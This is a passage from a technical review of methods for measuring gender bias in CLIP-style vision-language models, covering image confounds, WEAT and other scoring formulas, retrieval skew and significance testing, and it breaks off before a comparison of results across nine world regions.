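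If the women in a collection are better lit than the men, they will tend to score higher on both masculine and feminine adjectives, so much of the error will cancel out when researchers compare the two. But if the women smile more, the error remains, because a smile raises the scores for some traits and lowers them for others.

### Gender, race and age in the synthetic faces

With the other features controlled, two groups of words clearly separated men from women: flattering agency words such as "powerful" and unflattering communion words such as "threatening". Asian men had the highest scores on both. Smiling lowered men's scores on the "threatening" group but raised those of Asian and Black women, while White women's scores first fell and then rose.

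Black women's faces produced the most extreme scores. When frowning, they scored lowest of all six race-gender groups on seven of the eight groups of words. Smiling also raised their scores more steeply than any other group's for warmth, competence, flattering communion and conservative beliefs. Their competence score went from the lowest of any group to the highest. A test that used only smiling faces would therefore give the opposite result from one that used only frowning faces on how strongly CLIP associates Black women with competence.

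The effect of age also differed between groups. Competence scores fell with age for White women and more steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly constant for men. Black women's warmth scores were lowest in middle age, when White women's were highest. This warmth pattern doesn't match human ratings very well. Hausladen and colleagues cite a study in which people saw White women as less warm in middle age than in youth, but CLIP's scores showed that decline only for Black women.

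When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis with photographs of real adults, 38,744 from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace, the groups overlapped much more than in the generated images, and the age trends for Black women disappeared. The researchers think the patterns are hidden because expression, lighting and pose vary freely in the photographs. That is plausible given how much these features changed the scores, but the generated faces may also vary less within each group than real faces do, which would make the groups easier to tell apart.

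The choice of image collection affected even the overall gender gap. On a version of WEAT that measures gaps in standard deviations, the difference between men and women was −0.11 for CausalFace, −0.08 for FairFace and −0.36 for UTKFace. Negative numbers mean the trait words were closer to women. The gap was more than four times as large for UTKFace as for FairFace, although the model and the words were the same.

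The experiment covers only one CLIP model, two genders and three races. The faces of different ages all have the same expression, type of lighting and head position, so the results can't show whether a smile matters more for older women, for example. The synthetic men and women also differ in hair and beards, and slightly in the brightness of their clothes and backgrounds. Since the pictures show only faces, the results provide little evidence about scenes.

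### What the background contributes

Smith and colleagues tested how much of a gender gap can come from the scenes alone. They replaced words such as "man" and "his" in the captions with "person" and "their", then used a search program that compared captions by counting words and had no information about gender. They measured its results with MaxSkew, the logarithm of how over-represented the favored gender is among the top results. A score of 0 means neither gender is over-represented. If half the pictures show women, a score of 0.24 means about 64% of the top results show the favored gender.

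On a version of COCO with equal numbers of men and women, this word-counting program scored 0.25 for the top 25 results, and CLIP scored 0.24. Random ranking scored 0.14, because 25 random pictures rarely split evenly. By this measure, the program looks as biased as CLIP, although it only matches a caption about skateboarding with other skateboarding captions, most of which describe men.

Smith and colleagues then created GENSYNTH, a collection of edited pairs. They took COCO photographs that each showed one person, cut out the rectangle around the person and gave it to an image editor with instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman". They pasted the result back into the scene. After discarding poor edits, they had 3,973 photographs, each with a male and a female version. CLIP's score for the top 25 results was 0.27 with the original photographs and 0.23 with the edited pairs.

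Smith and colleagues conclude that scenes and backgrounds, rather than gender itself, largely explain the bias measured in vision-language models. Their results support only a weaker claim, since most of the bias score remained when the backgrounds were identical. A model that used only the background would rate both versions of a photograph equally and rank them side by side, so the top 25 would contain 12 pictures of one gender and 13 of the other, giving a bias score of about 0.04. The remaining 0.23 must come mostly from the edited part, which includes the person's gender but also anything else the editor changed.

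Five CLIP-type models had closer scores on the edited pairs (0.22 to 0.24) than on the original photographs (0.23 to 0.29). Some of the apparent difference in bias between models may therefore come from how they respond to scenes.

These searches used captions of everyday scenes. Hirota and colleagues included 85 adjectives, such as "kind" and "violent", along with 97 occupations. They blurred backgrounds, blacked out objects or shifted colors, and measured the bias again. People could still recognize the gender in at least 99.5% of the altered pictures. With ViT-B/32, a slight blur changed the bias score by 14% on COCO-gender and by 43% on PHASE. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed it by 12% to 22%, depending on the collection. Changes in brightness usually had little effect, which suggests that the other results weren't caused merely by altering the pictures.

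The background can make a gender gap look smaller or larger. Hirota and colleagues also asked assistants yes-or-no questions about people's traits, skills and suitability for jobs. On COCO-gender images, LLaVA-OneVision answered "yes" 1.13 percentage points more often for women than for men. When the backgrounds were slightly blurred, the gap grew to 3.01 points. EAGLE answered "yes" more often for men, and blurring shrank its gap from 0.57 to 0.35 points.

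Some of the most striking percentages come from very small gaps. Hirota and colleagues warn that altering the pictures can change how models rank. When they blacked out objects, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased assistant on FACET to the second most biased. But on the original pictures, the three least biased assistants had gaps of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 points, so the ranking already meant little.

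### Clothes, hair and make-up

People also differ in dress and styling, and most background edits leave these differences in place. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested these differences separately in *StylisticBias*. They generated 500 faces without make-up, glasses or jewelry, then made versions with one change each, such as a beard, red lipstick or a business suit. For each picture, six assistants had to choose between pairs of words such as "loving" and "cold".

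Gender had the smallest effect of the four personal characteristics in the study. Its average score was 0.030, which means the assistants chose the flattering word about six percentage points more often for one gender than for the other. Ethnicity scored 0.038, body type 0.069 and age 0.075. Among the changes in styling, new clothes raised the share of flattering choices by 4.6 points on average, facial hair by 4.2 and make-up by 3.7. The result for clothes is less certain, because those pictures show the whole body while the originals show only the head and shoulders.

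Beards and make-up are much more common on one gender than the other, so in ordinary photographs they could easily create a gap between men's and women's scores. The risk depends on the adjective. Styling had its largest effects on "stylish" and "wealthy", while its average effects on "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" were close to zero. An adjective list with many words about status or looks therefore needs stricter control over clothing than a list about honesty.

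In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the faces in 48 photographs of people in six occupations, so the clothes stayed the same. They made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders. They then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate each person's salary and education, and measured how far the answers for each gender differed from the answers for everyone. For salary, this difference was 44% smaller for women and 59% smaller for men than with a collection of ordinary photographs. For education, it was about 80% smaller for women and 88% smaller for men.

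The two collections contain different people, so the clothes and backgrounds may not explain the whole reduction. Some gender differences also remained with the edited faces. When the assistants had to choose between two versions of the same photograph, they tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the safer person to approach. Changing only the face can therefore still shift an assistant's judgment toward a gender stereotype, at least on questions about income and safety.

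### Repairing the pictures

Researchers can make the pictures of men and women more alike in several ways, all of them imperfect. The easiest is to use equal numbers of men and women, but this doesn't balance the scenes, as the word counter's score on balanced COCO showed. Researchers could also match the pictures by scene, but only on features that someone has labeled, and few collections label color or background.

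Cropping the pictures to the face removes most of the scene. Smith and colleagues object that we can then infer little from the result about natural photographs, which include the surroundings. Cropping also does not remove expression, hair or make-up.

A researcher can instead discard pictures with occupational cues, such as a nurse's uniform or a construction helmet, so that a model can't match "caring" with a uniform. But if more women than men appear in such uniforms, the filter removes more women, and those who remain may no longer be typical of the collection. Hirota and colleagues cite the more general concern that removing everything related to gender can also remove information a model should use, a problem called over-adjustment.

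Edited and generated pairs give the most control, but they can introduce stereotypes of their own. Smith and colleagues warn that editing may add pink clothes to make someone more feminine, or a beard to make someone more masculine. The pink clothes could then raise the score for "delicate." Smith and colleagues' automatic filter also favors simple scenes. Chen and colleagues found that editing a face can change the person's expression, apparent age or hair, and sometimes leaves a face that doesn't fit the body.

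Generating whole pictures is even harder, because changing one word of the description can also change the background. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) kept the layout similar by making the image generator reuse part of its internal calculations for each version of a picture. They generated 100 candidates for each description, and about 171,000 pictures passed several filters.

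Two of the filters use CLIP. The first discards pictures that don't match their description well enough, and the second discards sets in which CLIP can't recognize the intended race, gender or physical trait in enough of the pictures. The second filter raised the share of correct pictures in a sample from 90.8% to 97.5%. Filtering with CLIP is less suitable for a test of CLIP, because it may leave only men and women whose gender CLIP recognizes easily, which could exaggerate the difference between them.

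Errors in generated pictures can also be more common for some groups than for others. For *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023), an earlier version of the work, Howard, Madasu and colleagues checked 1,200 pictures by hand. The generator failed to produce a woman in 12% of the pictures that should have shown a Middle Eastern woman, but never failed to produce a Middle Eastern man. If pictures of men are counted as pictures of women, the measured gap between the two will be too small, in this case mainly for one ethnic group.

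Since no collection is free of such problems, Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score together with how much it changes when the pictures are altered. They also suggest combining the two into one number:

β = bias × (1 + α · Δ)

Here Δ is the average relative change and α is a weight the researcher chooses. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a change of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a change of 50%. But with α = 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second gets the better score. The order reverses only if α is greater than 2. Publishing the bias and the change separately is more informative, because the combined score depends heavily on an arbitrary weight.

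### Whether styling is part of gender

People express gender partly through clothes, hair, make-up and expression, so a remedy that makes men and women alike in all these respects may remove part of the stereotype the test is supposed to measure. Smith and colleagues also tried a simpler method, pasting a face of the other gender onto the person in a photograph. CLIP recognized the intended gender in only 67.9% of those pictures, compared with 95.5% when the editor had changed the whole person. This suggests that much of perceived gender lies outside the face, though poor image quality may also have contributed to the difference.

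The same styling can also affect men and women differently. In the experiment by Kolli and colleagues, long hair made assistants choose flattering words less often for men (by 2.1 points) and slightly more often for women (by 0.6). Multiple piercings lowered the rate for men by 2.3 points and raised it for women by 1.1. A researcher who gave everyone short hair and no piercings would miss these differences, even though judging men more harshly for long hair is a gender stereotype.

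The objection is much weaker for backgrounds and objects. A kitchen isn't part of how a woman looks, and if CLIP matches "caring" with kitchens, it may do so regardless of who is in them. An image search would still return more women for "caring" if its pictures showed more women than men in kitchens. This would affect users, but it isn't evidence that CLIP associates women themselves with caring.

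The right pictures therefore depend on the claim. Ordinary photographs are best for predicting how a search engine will treat the pictures of men and women that people upload. Pairs that differ only in gender give better evidence that a model links a trait to gender itself. Researchers can give the men and women in these pairs the same range of hairstyles, clothes and expressions, and publish the scores for each combination, so that an average doesn't hide a penalty for long-haired men or a reward for smiling women.

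## Turning similarities into a gender difference score

The model produces one cosine similarity for each pair of adjective and picture. Mandal and colleagues used ten adjectives and 1,260 pictures, which gives 12,600 similarities. Researchers then reduce the similarities to one or a few scores. They use different formulas, and the same similarities can produce a large score with one formula and zero with another.

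### One word at a time

Most scores start from the word-level difference, which is an adjective's mean similarity to pictures of men minus its mean similarity to pictures of women:

d(w) = mean cos(w, m) − mean cos(w, f)

Here w is the adjective's embedding, and the two means run over all pictures of men (m) and all pictures of women (f). A positive result means the adjective matches the pictures of men better.

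Suppose pictures of men have a mean similarity of 0.210 with "heroic" and 0.190 with "caring", and pictures of women have 0.200 and 0.210. The word-level difference is then +0.010 for "heroic" and −0.020 for "caring".

If every embedding has length one, the formula can also be written as a single product:

d(w) = w · (m̄ − f̄)

where m̄ and f̄ are the average embeddings of the two sets of pictures. The word-level difference therefore measures how far an adjective points along one direction in the embedding space, from the average picture of a woman to the average picture of a man. Everything that differs between the two sets affects this direction, including smiles and backgrounds. It is also the same for every adjective, so a few unusual photographs can shift all the scores at once.

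Telling a stereotype from a general tendency requires comparing the differences for several words. The +0.010 for "heroic" alone could mean that the model links heroism with men, or that these pictures of men score higher on every sentence about a person.

### Adding the words up or comparing them

Mandal and colleagues combine their ten adjectives into a summed gender difference:

summed gender difference = |ΣM − ΣW|

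ΣM is the total of the men's mean similarities over all the adjectives, and ΣW is the same total for women. In the example, the totals are 0.400 and 0.410, so the score is 0.010. Adding up the word-level differences and dropping the minus sign from the total gives the same result. Masculine and feminine adjectives count in the same way, so a stereotypical result for "heroic", which is positive, offsets a stereotypical result for "caring", which is negative.

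The stereotype contrast subtracts one group of adjectives from the other:

stereotype contrast = mean d(masculine adjectives) − mean d(feminine adjectives)

In the example, it is 0.010 − (−0.020) = 0.030. The two scores react very differently to changes in the similarities:

| Change to the example | "heroic" | "caring" | Summed difference | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.010 | −0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
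| Add 0.020 to both women's scores | −0.010 | −0.040 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Subtract 0.005 from both women's scores | +0.015 | −0.015 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Swap the men's two scores | −0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | −0.010 |

Adding 0.020 to both women's scores makes the summed difference five times as large, and subtracting 0.005 from both reduces it to zero. The contrast, which measures how far "heroic" leans toward men relative to "caring", stays at 0.030 in both cases because a constant change shifts both of its halves equally. Swapping the men's scores for the two adjectives reverses the stereotype and makes the contrast negative, but the summed difference is still 0.010 because the men's total is still 0.400.

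The summed difference measures whether pictures of one gender score higher over the whole list of adjectives. A claim about stereotypes requires the contrast, which measures whether masculine and feminine adjectives lean toward different genders. Mandal and colleagues published separate totals for the two kinds of adjectives, so anyone can calculate the contrast for their nine regions. They did a similar subtraction for positive and negative words such as "trustworthy" and "criminal", but not for the masculine and feminine adjectives.

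The contrast should use averages rather than totals unless the two lists are equally long. With 12 masculine and 10 feminine adjectives, adding 0.020 to all the women's scores would change a contrast of totals by 2 × 0.020 = 0.040.

Even a contrast of averages leaves out some information. In the second row of the table, both adjectives match women better, so an image search for "heroic" would tend to rank women first even though the contrast is stereotypical. Researchers should therefore publish the two averages alongside the contrast. The contrast also can't correct for adjective lists that differ in valence, or for a smile that raises the match with "caring" but not with "heroic".

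### Why some pictures score higher on everything

General offsets between groups occur in practice. Hausladen and colleagues found, for example, that images of Asian women scored higher on "a photo of a person" and images of Black men scored lower. On such neutral sentences, the scores of two synthetic people generated from the same random starting point were also correlated, at between 0.26 and 0.66 depending on the pair of groups. Features that such faces share, such as the background or face shape, therefore affect how well a picture matches even the word "person".

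CLIP's training allows such offsets. Half of the loss compares captions for the same picture, and adding a constant to all of a picture's similarities does not change that half. The other half compares pictures for the same caption, which limits the offsets but evidently does not eliminate them.

Hausladen and colleagues correct for the offset by subtracting each picture's similarity to the neutral sentence:

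Δ(i, w) = mean over t of [cos(i, t(w)) − cos(i, t(∅))]

Here, i is a picture, t(w) is a prompt template with the adjective in it, and t(∅) is the same template without an adjective. The mean is over the researchers' four templates. They then average the results over the pictures in a group and the words in a list.

In the second row of the table, the women's scores are 0.220 and 0.230. If the neutral sentence scores 0.205 for men and 0.225 for women, the corrected scores are +0.005 and −0.015 for men, and −0.005 and +0.005 for women. The word-level differences return to +0.010 and −0.020, and the summed difference to 0.010.

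The correction subtracts the same amount from a picture's score on every adjective, so it doesn't change the stereotype contrast. It helps with interpreting single words and removes a general offset from the summed difference, but masculine and feminine adjectives can still cancel each other out in the sum.

The correction also assumes that the neutral sentence fits every group equally well. Hausladen and colleagues found that, for 51% of the White synthetic faces, CLIP preferred "a photo of a person" to a sentence that also named the person's race. It did so for only 1% of the Black faces and 0.05% of the Asian ones. The word "person" therefore seems to have its own associations, and subtracting the neutral sentence's score can carry them into the corrected scores for single adjectives.

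### A zero point in the wrong place

The type of picture can cause an offset too. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) had three CLIP models classify 11,299 photographs as male or female. They subtracted each picture's similarity to a female text from its similarity to a male text and labeled the picture male if the result was above zero.

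With full faces, ViT-L/14 was right 95.5% of the time. With pictures of only the eyes, it classified 98.8% of the men correctly but just 54.9% of the women, because most of the women's scores had shifted upward, many of them past zero. The researchers then used training pictures to find a better threshold for each text. On separate test pictures, accuracy rose to 87.6% for women and fell to 82.5% for men. Much of the apparent preference for "male" therefore came from using zero as the threshold. Halving the pictures' resolution made little difference, so low resolution did not explain the preference.

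Reporting how often a model prefers "heroic" to "caring" has a similar problem, because the text "a photo of a heroic person" may score higher with close-up faces of any gender. The word-level difference avoids this because an offset from the text is the same for men and women and cancels out. The stereotype contrast also cancels an offset from one gender's pictures. Researchers can't realign a threshold for "heroic" the way Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues did for gender, because nobody has correct labels for who is heroic.

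### The WEAT effect size

WEAT expresses the difference between two groups of items in standard deviations. Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues published it in 2017 as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures by pressing keys as quickly as they can. If people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists infer that those people associate flowers with pleasantness.

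WEAT replaces reaction times with cosines. It needs two sets of targets, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

effect size = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / SD of s over X and Y together

For an adjective probe, X can be the masculine adjectives, Y the feminine adjectives, A the pictures of men and B the pictures of women. Then s is the word-level difference, and the effect size is the stereotype contrast divided by the standard deviation of the word-level differences.

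Dividing by the standard deviation makes models with differently spread cosines easier to compare, but it removes the size of the gap. For two equally long lists, the effect size equals:

C / √(V + C²/4)

where C is the contrast and V is the average variance within the two lists. If the contrast is 0.030 and the word-level differences within each list have a standard deviation of 0.015, the effect size is 1.41. It is also 1.41 if both numbers are ten times smaller. The effect size shows how consistently the two lists separate, and it can never exceed 2.

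The result also depends on which items serve as targets. If the pictures are the targets and the adjectives are the attributes, the numerator is still the contrast, but the denominator is the variation between pictures. In the example, men score 0.020 higher on "heroic" than on "caring" and women score 0.010 lower. If the standard deviation of this difference is 0.020 within each gender, it is 0.025 over all the pictures, and the effect size is 0.030 / 0.025 = 1.2. With the two adjectives as targets, the effect size is 2. Researchers who publish an effect size should therefore say which items they used as targets.

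Hausladen and colleagues used a single-category version, which scores each word separately:

effect size(w) = d(w) / SD of cos(w, z) over all pictures z

They chose it because nobody had confirmed that opposite words, such as those for high and low agency, are also opposites in CLIP's embedding space. If the scores for "heroic" have a standard deviation of 0.020 across all pictures, a difference of +0.010 for that word is half a standard deviation. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to 374 words in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, comparing each demographic group with everyone else in the collection. Unlike the stereotype contrast, these single-word scores include any general offset between the groups.

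### Versions of WEAT for pictures

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) replaced all the words with pictures. Their test of gender and careers, for example, compared pictures of men and women with pictures representing career and family. This let them test two models that had learned from pictures alone. Eight of their 15 tests matched biases that psychologists had documented in people. The other seven, which all used small sets of pictures, did not reach significance. Steed and Caliskan point out that this does not show an absence of bias.

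They also caution against comparing the effect sizes directly with those from human studies, because the Implicit Association Test measures associations in individuals, while an embedding test measures an average association learned from a body of data. A positive result applies only to the pictures in the test unless those pictures represent the wider category well.

Some models combine a word and a picture into one embedding, so the vector for "lawyer" changes with the picture beside it. For two such models, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, designed three versions of WEAT:

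- **All pictures together:** compares the word "man" with the word "woman" regardless of who is in the pictures, to find out whether the model has a bias at all.
- **Matching pictures only:** compares "man" with pictures of male lawyers and teachers, and "woman" with pictures of female ones, to find out whether visible counterexamples remove the bias.
- **Matching against non-matching pictures:** measures how much the association changes when the gender in the picture changes, to find out how much the bias depends on vision.

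Ross and colleagues collected 10,228 pictures for these tests. They found that showing a woman in a stereotypically male job did little to reduce the association, and that language influenced the bias more than vision did. In the version with all pictures, the effect sizes for gender and occupation ranged from 0.91 to 1.12 for the model VisualBERT and from 1.55 to 1.82 for ViLBERT.

The results for gender and career or family were less stable. VisualBERT's effect size was 0.86 with embeddings of single words and 1.05 with whole sentences, but −0.08 with words in the context of a sentence. A WEAT score can therefore depend on which of a model's embeddings the researcher uses.

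CLIP computes text and picture embeddings separately, so a photograph can't change the embedding of "caring". Researchers can use either words or pictures for each of the four sets. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports ranges of effect sizes across such combinations of words and pictures. Its text prompts are sentences with little content of their own, such as "This is the word …".

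### The case against WEAT

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They prove that when each target set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, because it is the difference between two numbers divided by their standard deviation, which is half the distance between them. The effect size for "heroic" and "caring" is 2, and would still be 2 if the word-level differences were +0.0001 and −0.0001.

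Ethayarajh and colleagues show how easily a researcher could exploit this. In their word embeddings, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". When they compared "dog" with "cat" using "womanly" and "manly", the effect size was 2.0, although the underlying difference in cosines was only 0.001.

Some of these results had a p-value of zero, but this means little with only two target words. WEAT's permutation test reassigns the target words to the two sets in every possible way, and the p-value is the share of arrangements that give a larger result than the original. Two words allow only two arrangements, whose results are equal in size and opposite in sign. The p-value is then 0 if the original result is positive and 0.5 if it is negative. If the test also counted ties, as permutation tests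 usually do, the p-values would be 0.5 and 1, neither of which is significant.

Longer lists reduce this problem. Ten adjectives can be split into two lists of five in 252 ways, so even with ties counted, the p-value can be as low as 1/252, or about 0.004. The effect size reaches 2 only if all the adjectives within each list have the same word-level difference. But a tiny, consistent gap can still produce a large effect size, so researchers should always publish the contrast in cosines alongside the effect size.

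Ethayarajh and colleagues also object that word frequency can distort the score. In the word embeddings they studied, vector length varies with word frequency, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Suppose that a neutral word's vector has length 1 and an inner product of 2 with the vectors for both "man" and "woman". If the "man" vector has length 5 and the "woman" vector length 4, the cosines are 0.4 and 0.5, so WEAT would classify the neutral word as female. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this often has little effect in practice, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common.

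The proof does not carry over directly to an adjective probe, because it applies to embeddings that summarize how often words occur together, while CLIP is trained on cosines. The attributes in the probe are also pictures, which have no word frequency. Still, the neutral-sentence results show a similar problem in CLIP, since pictures of one group can score higher on everything. The contrast cancels that offset, so WEAT with two lists of adjectives does too, but the single-category version does not.

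Ethayarajh and colleagues propose to replace WEAT with the relational inner product association, or RIPA:

RIPA(w) = w · b

Here b is the main direction of the differences between paired words, such as "man" minus "woman" and "male" minus "female". Unlike WEAT's effect size, the score keeps the size of a gap. The word-level difference has almost the same form, but uses the average difference between pictures of men and women instead of b.

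*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) uses RIPA for single words but not for indirect stereotypes, because RIPA needs paired words and emphasizes individual associations that may be harmful only in aggregate. Pictures from a web search also lack natural pairs, although photographs edited to have a male and a female version do have them.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) accepts that WEAT is sensitive to word frequency, but uses it because it was the most common measure and RIPA covered fewer languages and kinds of bias. These practical reasons don't answer the objections. The paper also notes that researchers first used WEAT as an indicator of bias and later as a predictor of bias in embedding spaces, and calls the reasoning behind that change "somewhat muddy".

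### Who appears at the top of a search

The scores so far use all the pictures, but someone who searches for "a photo of a heroic person" sees only the best matches. Skew measures the share of a group among the top k pictures relative to a desired share:

Skew@k = ln(actual share / desired share)

If women make up 64 of the top 100 pictures and the desired share is half, the skew is ln(0.64 / 0.50) = 0.25 for women and ln(0.36 / 0.50) = −0.33 for men. MaxSkew, which Smith and colleagues used to compare backgrounds, is the larger of the two numbers, here 0.25.

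Hausladen and colleagues calculated skew for the top 1,000 pictures and describe the gender results as close to zero. The average skew for women was 0.13 with the synthetic faces, 0.10 with FairFace and 0.26 with UTKFace. But if the desired share is half, a skew of 0.26 means that about 65% of the pictures show women, which a user of an image search would probably notice. They averaged over words for many different traits, so the figure is better evidence of a general offset in favor of women than of a stereotype.

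They also calculated a score called NDKL, which measures how far the shares are from the desired ones at every position in the ranking, with more weight on the top positions. For gender, the score was at most 0.02. It is low partly because even a split of 65% to 35% contributes only about 0.05 at any one position.

Hamidieh and colleagues measure retrieval skew with normalized entropy among the top 100 pictures:

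H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g) / ln G

Here p(g) is group g's share of the top 100 and G is the number of groups. The score is 1 if all groups have equal shares and 0 if only one group appears. With two genders, the score is 0.94 for a split of 64 to 36 and 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10.

Like the summed gender difference, entropy doesn't show which gender is favored. Suppose that, out of 100 images each, "heroic" returns 90 men and "caring" returns 90 women. The average entropy is 0.47, the same as if both words returned 90 women. The first result is a strong stereotype, while the second may be a general offset toward women. To distinguish them, a researcher can subtract the average share of men for feminine adjectives from the average share for masculine adjectives. The difference is 80 percentage points in the first case and 0 in the second.

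Retrieval scores can also disagree with averages, because the top results depend on the highest-scoring pictures. For example, men and women might both average 0.200 on "heroic", with a standard deviation of 0.012 for men and 0.010 for women. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and the collection has equal numbers of each gender, about 75% of the pictures scoring above 0.225 show men. The word-level difference is zero, but most of the top results are male. Men would also make up most of the bottom of the ranking, where few users would see them.

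Retrieval scores are more useful than averages for predicting what an image search returns. The stereotype contrast is better for studying associations, because it uses every picture and does not depend on the choice of k. Vision-language assistants do not provide cosine similarities, so researchers often compare the probabilities of the answer "yes" instead, which they can combine in the same ways.

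### Testing a score against chance

A different sample of pictures or words would have given a somewhat different score. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) estimated this uncertainty with several standard methods in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*. They used 220 cropped face photographs, half of perceived men and half of perceived women, and 150 phrases about six kinds of work, such as technical and domestic labor. They put each phrase into several neutral templates, averaged the resulting embeddings, and calculated word-level differences with four CLIP models.

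A bootstrap over pictures estimates the uncertainty in each phrase's score. The program draws 110 times at random from the 110 pictures of men, putting each picture back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It does the same for the pictures of women, then recalculates the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form a confidence interval.

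The width of the interval depends on how much the similarities vary and how many pictures there are. Mandal and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.015 for their scores. With a standard deviation of 0.012 and 110 pictures per gender, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.012²/110 + 0.012²/110) ≈ 0.003

The difference of +0.010 in the example would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but a difference of 0.002, which is common in adjective probes, would not. The margin is usually smaller for the stereotype contrast, because variation that shifts all of a picture's scores together cancels out. The program should therefore keep all of a picture's scores together when it samples that picture.

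For the six categories, Konavoor and colleagues used a bootstrap over phrases, which estimates how much a category's average would change with other phrases of the same kind. Using 100,000 faces can give a very narrow interval for the ten adjectives that Mandal and colleagues used, but ten other adjectives might still give a different result. A bootstrap over their five masculine adjectives would leave out "boyish" in about a third of the draws, so the interval would reflect how much the result depends on that word. Resampling pictures and words together accounts for both kinds of uncertainty.

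### The label-swap null

Konavoor and colleagues also asked how large the scores would be if gender made no difference. They pooled all the faces, split them at random into two groups of 110, and recalculated the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs. This average is never exactly zero, because even two random groups differ a little. Repeating the split many times gives a baseline, the label-swap null:

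| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | RN50 | RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference with the real labels | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Average difference with random labels | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Real divided by random | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

The observed differences were about twice the baseline in all four models. They are too large to be raw differences in cosine, which are usually measured in thousandths. They would be typical if the researchers multiplied the cosines by 100, as CLIP does in training, but the paper does not mention this scaling.

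A ratio of 2 suggests that the model responds to some difference between the two sets of faces. The ratio isn't a p-value, which would require counting how many random splits produced an average as large as the observed one. Because all the phrases share the same faces, one lopsided split can raise many of the differences at once, so the null results may vary widely.

The ratio also rises with the number of pictures, because the baseline shrinks, so it doesn't measure how strong the bias is. If real differences and chance variation both follow normal distributions, using four times as many pictures would raise a ratio of 2 to about 3.6 for the same model. The small gap between 2.00 and 1.84 is therefore weak evidence that the first two models, which use a transformer design, are more biased than the other two.

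The label-swap null, which swaps the gender labels of the pictures, can't separate a stereotype from an offset either. If the women's faces score higher on every phrase, the observed average exceeds the baseline even if no phrase is more feminine than another. A better test for an adjective probe would randomly reassign the labels "masculine" and "feminine" among the adjectives and recalculate the contrast, as WEAT's permutation test does. A general offset doesn't affect this test. Swapping the pictures' labels is still useful if the researcher recalculates the contrast each time, because it shows whether the particular faces could have produced the contrast by chance.

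The category results of Konavoor and colleagues are much less reliable than their procedure. They report that domestic labor leans toward men (+1.180) and technical labor toward women (−0.898), but the individual phrases closest to men include "carpenter" and "engineer", and those closest to women include "nurse" and "caregiver". For five of the six categories, the score falls outside its own confidence interval. The interval for domestic labor has a lower end (0.097) above its upper end (0.080). The paper also gives a total of 150 phrases, but its breakdown by category adds up to 320. These errors make the category scores unusable as evidence about which kinds of work CLIP associates with men or women.

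### Many words and many pictures

Testing many words creates false positives. If a researcher tests 150 phrases at the usual 5% level and gender makes no difference to any of them, about 7.5 will appear significant on average. With the 374 words that Hamidieh and colleagues tested, about 19 would. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 150 phrases would need a p-value below 0.00033. Konavoor and colleagues describe no such correction. Their lists of the phrases closest to men and women are therefore best treated as candidates for a second test with new faces, especially since the most extreme scores in a long list are partly due to luck.

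A large collection has the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes significant. Hausladen and colleagues used 38,744 FairFace photographs. With the same standard deviation of 0.012 and about half the photographs showing each gender, the margin of error falls from 0.003 to about 0.00024. A word-level difference of 0.0005 would then be clearly significant, although it is only 4% of a standard deviation. If CLIP divided the probability for one text between a man's and a woman's picture whose similarities differed by that amount, one picture's share would be only 1.05 times as large as the other's.

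## Comparing gender difference scores across nine world regions

Researchers also compare gender difference scores between groups of people, for example to see whether a model stereotypes women from one part of the world more than women from another. Mandal and colleagues compared nine world regions by the summed gender difference and concluded that CLIP's gender bias is greatest where society is least equal. Their figures don't support this conclusion for stereotypes. Comparing the regions by the stereotype contrast instead changes the ranking, and the link with equality disappears.

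### How the audit worked

Mandal and colleagues searched Google Images for "man" and "woman", translated into a main language of each region, such as Hindi for South Asia and Swahili for Sub-Saharan Africa. They used a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and opened a new private browser window for each search. They kept 70 pictures per gender and region, or 1,260 in total.

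The regions follow the regional groups of the United Nations, with some groups split to cover more cultures, according to Abhishek Mandal's *Auditing Imbalance and Bias in Deep Neural Networks for Multimedia Content Analytics* (2024), a doctoral thesis that repeats the audit. Each region has one search language and one or two countries, so a Hindi search from India represents all of South Asia, including Pakistan and Bangladesh.

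For each region and gender, the researchers averaged each adjective's cosine similarity over the 70 pictures. They then added up the averages for the five masculine adjectives and, separately, for the five feminine ones. A total of 0.96 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.19 per word. These are the published totals, with the summed gender difference in the last column:

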